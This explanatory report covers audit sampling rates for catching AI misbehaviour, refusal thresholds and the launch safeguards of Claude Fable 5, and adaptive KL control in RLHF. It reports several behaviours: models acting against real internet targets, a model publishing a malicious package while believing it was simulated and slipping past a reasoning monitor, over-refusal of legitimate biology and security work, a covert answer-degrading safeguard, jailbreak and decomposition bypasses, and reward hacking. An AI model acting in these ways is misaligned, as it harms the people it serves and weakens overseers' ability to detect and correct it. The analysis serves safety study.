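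The search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them made up the three incidents. A random sample would have needed 39% of the runs, or about 55,000, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Sampling 25% of the runs would have given an 82% chance, 5% a 26% chance, and 0.2% a 1.2% chance. Catching all three incidents would have required a higher rate, because two of them consisted of a single run, and a 95% chance of sampling one particular run takes a 95% sampling rate.

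In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is. An auditor would have to sample 26% of the runs, or about 32, for a 95% chance of including at least one of those ten. The required percentage doesn't depend on the total number of runs, so if the ten bad runs were in a huge collection, the auditor would still have to sample 26% of it and would have far more to read.

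ai.rud.is also claims that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. This is unconfirmed. Anthropic wrote in August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It gave no rate for that sample. The UK institute's runs were also part of its own testing, whereas the 0.2% rate was for Anthropic's internal traffic.

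The July search was incomplete because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who reads everything in an incomplete sampling frame (the list from which a sample is drawn) still cannot find what is missing from it.

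*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

Finding all four known incidents again is some evidence that the search works, but four out of four shows only that the detection rate is at least about 47%, with 95% confidence. Undiscovered incidents might also look different from the four that were known in advance. The clean result also covers only serious cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The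 company judged these much less severe, with minimal real-world effects.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the original three incidents. Live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning caught two of the incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. This reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, so sampling every transcript would not have corrected the mistake.

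### Auditing almost everything

OpenAI chose a much higher rate for its internal coding agents. In March 2026 it reported monitoring 99.9% of their traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and people review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. Anthropic's 100% rate covered only outputs, while the monitor that also read prompts covered a quarter of the most consequential coding actions. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Anthropic's cover many more kinds of internal use.

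OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in about five months, according to AI News. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming. That is at most one alert per 20,000 trajectories, few enough for people to read every flagged conversation. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as coherent scheming.

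At this coverage, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the monitor's detection rate, and little from sampling. If 20 million trajectories produce no alert at the highest level and the monitor detects every case of scheming, the rule of three puts the true rate below about one in 6.7 million, or at most three cases. If the monitor detects only 1% of cases, there could have been 300.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, along with cases they had not. If there had been 30 such reports, and if they were a random sample of all misbehaviour, this would establish a detection rate of at least 90%. But employees report what they happen to notice, which is probably also what a monitor detects most easily. Testers can plant subtler misbehaviour to check whether the monitor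 catches it, but only the kinds they think of.

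## Where should refusal begin, and what happened when the line was set early?

An audit finds harm after a model has done its work. Refusals can prevent the harm, but they also turn away people who meant none, and those people notice at once. Developers can draw the line between answering and refusing by training the model itself or by adding a separate classifier that can block a request or pass it to a weaker model.

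### Two places to draw the line

The point at which a model itself starts refusing depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in its training data and on the rewards for answering and refusing. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 10% of the harmful training requests and 1% of the harmless ones. If half of all the training requests are harmful, a request containing the phrase is harmful 91% of the time. If only 1% are harmful, the figure is 9%. Suppose also that the model gains 1 point for answering a harmless request, loses 9 for answering a harmful one, and gets nothing for refusing. Answering scores higher on average than refusing only if the chance of harm is below 10%. A model that learned these odds exactly would refuse requests with the phrase if half its training requests were harmful, and answer them if only 1% were. Harmful requests are rare in real use, so training on enough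 of them to learn from will tend to make the model overestimate the danger.

When refusal is enforced outside the model, a classifier's threshold sets the line. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a two-stage system for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier. The classifier then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

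*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) logged classifier blocks separately from the models' own refusals, because users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal but nothing they say next can change a classifier block.

### Measuring refusals

A model over-refuses when it declines a request that is safe to answer. The opposite error, harmful compliance, is helping with a request it should have declined. XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, used 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and found that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

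*Door-in-the-Face Requests* ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections through six models and found that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so scores on them now barely differ between models.

Anthropic has its own tests for both errors, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It runs them both on the API, the programming interface for developers, with no added instructions, and on its Claude.ai website, where a system prompt gives the model safety instructions before the conversation starts.

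| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Safe responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The system prompt changes where the model starts refusing, without retraining. For Fable 5.1, it cut harmful responses from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised over-refusal from zero to 0.34%. The trade-off looks favorable, but the scores depend on what the graders count as harmful. In one conversation, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Under Anthropic's deliberately strict grading, such an answer can count as harmful because of its practical detail.

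Anthropic ran all of these tests without the classifiers it uses in production. In them, Fable 5 on the API refused one harmless request in 10,000. Biologists who tried the model in June 2026 met refusals far more often.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The questions came in sets of three that posed the same task with different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

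These rates are a poor measure of a model's judgement. A model that refused every prompt in the riskiest group and no others would have a refusal rate of 33%, and so would one that refused a third of each group at random. Youden's J, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, would be 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

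J has limits too. On the riskiest prompts, nine of the 18 frontier models often hedged and then helped anyway, which a count of refusals does not show. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse all of those prompts. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote.

Weidener and colleagues also found signs that Anthropic enforced its line mostly outside the model. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code. Rewording the system prompt changed the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, but changed those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. The rewording test used only 36 prompts, but the difference is large.

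Even a low refusal rate can be a serious problem for automated research, because one refusal may stop the whole process. If a program calls a model 20 times and each call has a 2% chance of a refusal, about a third of its runs will fail.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small group of vetted partners. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests flagged in the first three areas, and users saw a notice about the switch. The API refused flagged requests unless the developer had set up a fallback.

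Almost all biology queries triggered Fable 5's classifiers, which Anthropic accepted so that it could launch earlier. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision later. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had fallbacks.

This average was a poor measure of how often biologists were blocked. If 3% of sessions concern biology and a classifier blocks all of those and no others, its overall block rate is 3%, even though it blocks biologists 100% of the time.

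Complaints began within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collected several, including a bug report from someone who couldn't get help editing a security architect's CV. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

Security researchers had similar trouble. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), they found that Fable declined anything that touched on their field, even a request for help reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, who has worked in security for many years, said that Fable treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work, though writing secure code is ordinary good programming practice. He suspected that the classifier relied heavily on keywords.

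Another possible cause of some of the odder blocks is text that the user never typed. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results. Any of this text can trigger a block, and the user may not know which text did.

### Safeguards that users could not see

When the safeguard for AI development detected a request about, for example, the infrastructure for training large models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic's system made the answer worse without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

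The reaction was much angrier than the one to the visible blocks, and came from some of Anthropic's usual allies as well as its critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the restriction would increase the imbalance of power.

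Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal, but the restriction itself stayed. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company cited its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the risk of foreign adversaries using Claude to catch up with the United States.

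Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. According to the company, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, so a visible safeguard has to block a wide range of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A hidden safeguard doesn't give the attacker that feedback, so it can block fewer harmless requests.

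But users can't report a mistake they can't see, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claim that mistakes were few. And although the safeguard affected a tiny share of requests, anyone working on AI who got a poor answer from Fable had to wonder whether the safeguard had caused it. Anthropic apologised and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

The company now also discourages probing by charging for it. Since at least September, customers have paid for requests that the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model responds. Anthropic says it has the fewest false positives in these areas, but a user whose harmless question is blocked by one of these classifiers still pays.

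### What the benchmark scores showed

Complaints don't show how often a classifier is wrong, but independent testers soon had figures for particular subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares several of these figures. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It also published two sets of scores. In one, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's classifiers blocked, and in the other, each blocked question counted as a failure.

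On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Fable scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without it, ranking 94th. The whole difference comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in Fable's place, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who read only that index would have concluded that the safeguards hardly mattered.

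The higher GPQA score reflects the service that users of Anthropic's app got, and the lower score reflects what API customers with no fallback got. The higher score suggests that the blocks did little harm to app users on questions of this kind, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of them. The blocks also offered little protection, since anyone with bad intentions could have asked Opus 4.8 directly. The harm from a wrong block and the benefit of a right one both depend on how much better the stronger model is at the task.

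That gap is probably wider for long projects than for exam questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards interrupted about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks were mostly scientific and may have been harder to begin with, so the fallback may not account for the whole difference.

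### A margin for error

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

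In its account of the episode, Anthropic explained that it sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any of the company's previous launches. The margin compensates for the classifier's mistakes, because a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will still be blocked. A weak jailbreak, which shifts the line slightly, gives access only to requests in the margin. Getting help with something dangerous takes a stronger jailbreak, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

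The cost formula for thresholds gives a wide margin when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. According to Anthropic, the margin also worked, since the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government still considered the bypass serious enough to restrict the model. A wide margin reduces the harm a jailbreak can do, but it also blocks more harmless requests, and getting past those refusals can look like a security failure.

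Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had therefore made the line in cybersecurity stricter after the launch, although it had expected to relax it.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the restrictions. On 7 August, it announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data from the rules. Fable would now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker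 model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

Raising the threshold would also have cut fallbacks, but it would have let more harmful requests through. A better classifier can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. The invented figures below assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 3 standard deviations apart for the old classifier and 4.1 for the better one.

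| Classifier and threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, strict threshold | 25% | 1% |
| Old classifier, looser threshold | 3.75% | 11% |
| Better classifier, same miss rate as at first | 3.75% | 1% |
| Better classifier, stricter threshold | 15.5% | 0.1% |

The second and third rows both cut false alarms by 85%, and a user would see no difference between them. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but did not publish a miss rate.

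The 85% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier produced 100,000 fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests, and the new one produces 15,000. The reduction is 85% whether the new classifier catches all ten harmful requests or only five.

Rewriting the rules also changed which requests the classifier was supposed to block, which affects the error rate even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block the request. Anthropic intends to block professional drug design, so when a chemist asks Fable for help designing a medicine and gets Opus 5 instead, the block is not a false positive. The chemist would still be unable to use Fable for this work even if the false positive rate fell to zero.

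Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model is better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The table's last row helps explain this, since a better classifier leaves room for a stricter threshold. Anthropic had also relaxed one of its rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

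Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, adds blocks on research into new ways of breaking widely used encryption. The blocks apply to Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including for customers Anthropic has verified for cybersecurity work. The company expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or about one in 17,000, but warns that they may block legitimate work in number theory and computational complexity. As with biology in June, the average is low because few users work in these fields, and the rate for those who do could be many times higher.

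### Was a strict start right?

The case for a strict start is that its errors are easier to reverse. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and no later correction could undo an attack. The harm to a biologist who has to use a weaker model for two months is usually much smaller than that of an attack. Meanwhile, everyone else could use the model. Despite his complaints, Suiche thought that blocking too much and then loosening was more acceptable than the reverse. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped that the company would tune them over time.

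But a strict line can also make people less safe. Guardrails and vetting programmes intended to stop malicious hackers now also hinder legitimate network defenders, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. A programmer who can't get a code review may ship a flaw that the review would have found. Blocking medical research also does harm, although nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. And a company that blocks harmless work needs its users to trust that it will relax its restrictions when it can. Anthropic's hidden safeguard damaged that trust in the same week that the company was asking for patience.

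The argument for strictness is more convincing in biology than in cybersecurity. A single missed request in biology could contribute to a catastrophe, and most people who ask everyday health questions get a good answer from the fallback. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same help as attackers, and in the Amazon case weaker models could already provide that help. The biology line loosened about eight weeks after the launch, which supports Anthropic's claim that the strict setting was temporary.

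Outsiders can't check whether that loosening was safe. They can estimate how often a classifier blocks harmless requests by sending it some, but to estimate how often it misses harmful ones, they would have to send truly dangerous requests and have experts judge the answers. That estimate might soon be out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

The best public evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in the company's own cybersecurity test set. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests but never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the job into requests that each looked harmless and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Gray Swan, another company, used an automated attacker on 200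 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

These results show that the safeguards are hard to break with the methods the testers tried, but they don't show what share of harmful requests from real users gets through. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, so it could estimate that share by auditing requests its classifiers didn't flag. If a random sample of 3,000 unflagged biology requests contained no harmful ones, Anthropic could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged biology requests were harmful.

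## Does adaptive KL control remove the need to choose?

Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology classifier after launch, but the KL coefficient β can change only during training. A controller like the one in the lie-detector follow-up can adjust β to keep the drift near a target. Such controllers have existed since 2017 and can save a developer much trial and error. But someone still has to choose the target, and the best target depends on facts the controller does not measure.

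### Doubling and halving

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in rounds. The model makes a batch of attempts, and the algorithm then updates the model on that batch. Too large an update can ruin the model, so one version of PPO penalises the KL divergence between the model before the update and the model after it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, explain that it is hard to find one β that works across different problems, or even throughout a single problem, because conditions change as the model learns. In their adaptive version, the developer instead chooses a target for the drift per update, and the program checks the result each time:

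- If the drift is less than the target divided by 1.5, it halves β.
- If the drift is more than 1.5 times the target, it doubles β.
- Otherwise it leaves β alone.

The starting value of β hardly matters under this rule, since ten doublings will correct a value that is a thousand times too small. Schulman and colleagues chose the numbers 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them.

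They tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. Adaptive penalties scored between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the target, and fixed ones between 0.62 and 0.72. The best score, 0.82, came from clipping, a different method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage (here 20%) in one update. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) later proved in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. Clipping is therefore also a kind of adaptive penalty, and its limit still has to be tuned, since a limit of 30% scored only 0.70.

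None of these methods limits the total drift, because they measure each update's drift only from the model just before that update. Suppose the model's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width, and each of 100 updates moves the curve by 0.01 nats. The model ends up 100 nats from where it started if the updates all push in the same direction, and about 1 nat away if their directions are random.

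### A target for the total

Language models need a limit on total drift, since the reward model is most reliable near the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore built a controller that measures KL divergence from a fixed reference. They had noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made the models hard to compare. Their rule has two steps:

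e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The gain, 0.1, sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the model has drifted 9. The relative error is 0.5, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and multiplying by the gain gives 0.02, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β takes about 35 updates to double. With the same target, the 2017 rule would leave β unchanged at 9 nats, the edge of its band, and double it in a single update at 9.1.

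The limit on the error keeps a single odd batch from changing β much, since a reading of 60 nats has no more effect than one of 7.2. But it also slows the controller. Raising β tenfold takes at least 116 updates, and the model can keep drifting in the meantime.

Adaptive control can also disrupt training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without an adaptive controller, starting from β = 0.05. Without KL control, the model reached a high reward but drifted very far. With the controller, the reward began to fall partway through training because the model had already drifted far and the growing penalty eventually outweighed the reward.

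### Adding memory and anticipation

Engineers have long dealt with slow or unstable controllers by using PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, applies it to β while training a model that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and object tracking. The rule is

new β = β · (1 + K_p · e + K_i · I + K_d · (e − previous e))

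where e is again the relative error. The proportional term, with a gain K_p of 0.30, responds to the present error. In the integral term, I is the running total of past errors, so a small error that lasts will build up a stronger response; its gain K_i is 0.05. The derivative term has a gain K_d of 0.10 and responds to the change since the last reading. It raises β early if the drift is growing and holds β back if the drift is already shrinking.

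Zhou's target is 0.15 nats per token. If the last two readings were 0.165 and 0.18, the relative error rose from 0.1 to 0.2. With a running total of 0.6, the proportional, integral and derivative terms add 6%, 3% and 1%, so β rises by 10%. If the next reading is exactly on target, the terms are 0%, 3% and −2%, and β still rises by 1%. A large running total can push β well past the right value, so Zhou caps the total at 5, where the integral term alone would add 25% at every update. The program also keeps β between 0.001 and 100, smooths the readings, and leaves out the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

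After its main training, Pixelis keeps learning from unlabelled questions by treating the answer most of its attempts agree on as correct. Over 8,000 such updates, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%, with a median drift of about 0.16 nats per token. Without the KL control, the drift passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. Some restraint was clearly necessary, but the test compared the controller only with no control, so a well-chosen fixed β might also have worked.

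### β as a price

Another family of methods starts from a limit instead of a penalty: get the highest reward possible without drifting more than a certain number of nats. Mathematicians solve such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is the price of the limited quantity. Here it is the extra reward that one more nat of drift would earn, and it plays the same part as β. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which is about a different kind of model, gives a typical update:

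new λ = max( 0, λ + η · (KL − budget) )

The penalty weight λ rises while the model's drift is over the limit and falls while it is under, reaching zero if the model would stay under the limit without a penalty. The step size η has to suit the scale of the reward, because the rule adds to λ instead of multiplying it. With a limit of 6 nats, a drift of 9 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.03, which is a 60% increase if λ was 0.05 and a 0.6% increase if it was 5.

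Some recent methods calculate the KL multiplier instead of adjusting it by trial and error. *TROLL* (2025) solves for the multiplier that just meets the KL limit, and *QUATRO* (2026) gives every query its own limit and multiplier. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each training example in DPO. This finer control avoids the compromise of using one β for every question, but *TROLL* and *QUATRO* still require someone to set a number for the limit, and both limit the change from the previous model, as PPO does.

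The limit can also apply to the reward itself, which is closer to what people care about, as Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes its own version of this method. The developer first trains without a KL penalty and compares the proxy reward with a gold reward to find the proxy score beyond which more training does harm. The real run then aims for that score. The paper also had to change how the multipliers are updated, because the original formula kept them high for too long after the model had met its constraints. This approach regulates the right thing, but it relies on the gold reward, and a developer who had one could stop training when it peaked.

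Safe RLHF, another method from 2023, trains a second model on human labels of harmfulness to score how harmful each answer is. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective as maximising reward minus β times the KL divergence while keeping the average harm score below a limit. The adjustable weight applies to this estimated harm, and someone still has to choose β separately. The same is true of *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

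A limit on average cost also lets many very safe answers offset a few terrible ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a further objection, that the usual guarantees hold only on average over the training run. The model can swing between too cautious and too harmful, meet the limit on average, and still be at either extreme when training ends. Developers of large models cannot fix this by averaging the parameters from the whole run. The paper proposes a penalty with a fixed coefficient, applied whenever the expected cost exceeds the limit.

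### Moving the reference model

Instead of changing β, a developer can change the reference model from which the KL penalty measures distance. With reference resets, the current model becomes the new reference model at regular intervals. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares reference resets with a fixed β and a decaying β.

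In theory, resetting the reference model and decaying β should produce the same policy. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of an answer by exp(reward/β), up to normalisation. After k stages the total factor is exp(k · reward/β), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested a schedule that kept the original reference model and divided β by the stage number.

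The experiments trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, and reset the reference every 200 steps. For Pythia 1B, a decaying β clearly beat a fixed one but did not match resets. In a related comparison, a run with a fixed β of 0.06 and a run with a β of 0.3 and resets reached similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

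The table gives the share of summaries that the gold judge preferred to a reference summary, after a search for a good β with each method.

| Model | Fixed β | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the path that training takes. A high reward can sit on a sharp peak, where a tiny change in the model's parameters makes the reward drop. They argue that reward models are often wrong at such peaks, because true quality rarely changes so abruptly between similar answers. In their runs, the gradient rose sharply after each reset. Once the reward had levelled off, both the gradient and the reward model's errors on the current answers shrank. The next stage then began in a region where the reward model was more accurate, and the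 new penalty kept the model near it. With a decaying β, the penalty still measures distance from the original model, so it doesn't keep the model in that region.

The measurements fit this explanation, but the supporting proof assumes continuous actions, which text does not have. Resets also did worse on general instructions, beating a fixed β for one size of Qwen model and losing to it for two. Penalising the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, did best at all three sizes, though the strength of the gradient penalty also needed tuning.

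Resets also make the drift harder to see. In the earlier example of an exploit that scores 5 points, a β of 5 without resets held the exploit to 2.7% of answers. After five full stages with resets, the exploit appears in 60% of answers, the same share as with a β of 1 and no resets. The model is then 2.09 nats from where it began, but the KL used in the penalty never exceeds about 0.12 nats, because every reset returns it to zero. Resets would also gradually remove the protection that a fairly honest reference model gave in the lie-detector experiments.

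### Scaling the penalty with the reward

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to find the right button or field in a screenshot. It multiplies β by each answer's reward as a fraction of the maximum possible, so higher-scoring answers face a stronger KL penalty. The researchers reason that these answers are the most likely to cause over-optimisation.

| Penalty | β | Accuracy |
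|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.04 | 83.4% |
| Fixed | 0.0001 | 85.6% |
| None | 0 | 84.7% |
| Scaled with reward | 0.0001 | 87.4% |
| Scaled with reward | 0.000001 | 77.5% |

The scaled penalty beat the best fixed one by 1.8 percentage points, but only with the right base value. The last row is odd, because a penalty that small should act almost like no penalty, yet accuracy was 7.2 points lower. Changing the number of answers per question from six to eight also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. If results can move that much for other reasons, a gain of 1.8 points is weak evidence that scaling helped. Scaling also lowers the average penalty, so a somewhat smaller fixed β might have had part of the same effect.

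### What the developer still chooses

| Method | What it regulates | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling and halving (Schulman and colleagues) | Drift per update | Target, width of the band, size of each change |
| Proportional control (Ziegler and colleagues) | Total drift | Target, gain, limit on the error |
| PID control (Zhou) | Drift per token | Target, three gains, two limits on β, cap on the running total, smoothing, warm-up |
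| Lagrangian methods | Drift or estimated harm | Budget, step size |
| Reference resets (Ackermann and colleagues) | Drift within a stage | β, length of a stage |
| Reward-scaled penalty (Kang and colleagues) | Nothing measured over time | Base β, maximum reward |

Zhou's controller replaces a fixed β with nine other numbers. Most of them probably matter less than the fixed β did, as the 2017 tests suggest for the band and the size of each change, but some of the limits affect the result. In the lie-detector study that used a controller, β reached its lower limit of 0.05 at every detection rate, so the limit determined the penalty for part of each run.

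Adaptive control also doesn't always remove the need to search for a good β. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive controller but still tried starting values from 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers then discarded any run that ended more than 20 nats from the reference model, because in their experience large drifts coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

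### Does a target carry over better than β?

The best argument for controllers is that a KL target is safer to reuse than a β, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. In the exploit example, the exploit reaches 11% of answers at β = 2, which is a drift of 0.17 nats. If a new reward model doubled every score, the exploit would reach 60% at the same β. A controller with a target of 0.17 nats would raise β to 4 and hold the exploit at 11%.

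A KL target also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that only the KL distance travelled mattered. A controller could also set the β that Aouad and colleagues' rule does not specify.

But ignoring the scale of the reward is a mistake when the scale is meaningful. Suppose the new reward model is better and overrates the exploit by only 1 point instead of 5. With β fixed at 2, the exploit would appear in 1.6% of answers. The controller would measure less drift than its target and cut β to 0.4, which would bring the exploit back to 11%. A drift target makes the model drift by the full amount even when there is little to gain from it. Setting a higher minimum for β would prevent this, but then the developer would have to choose a β again.

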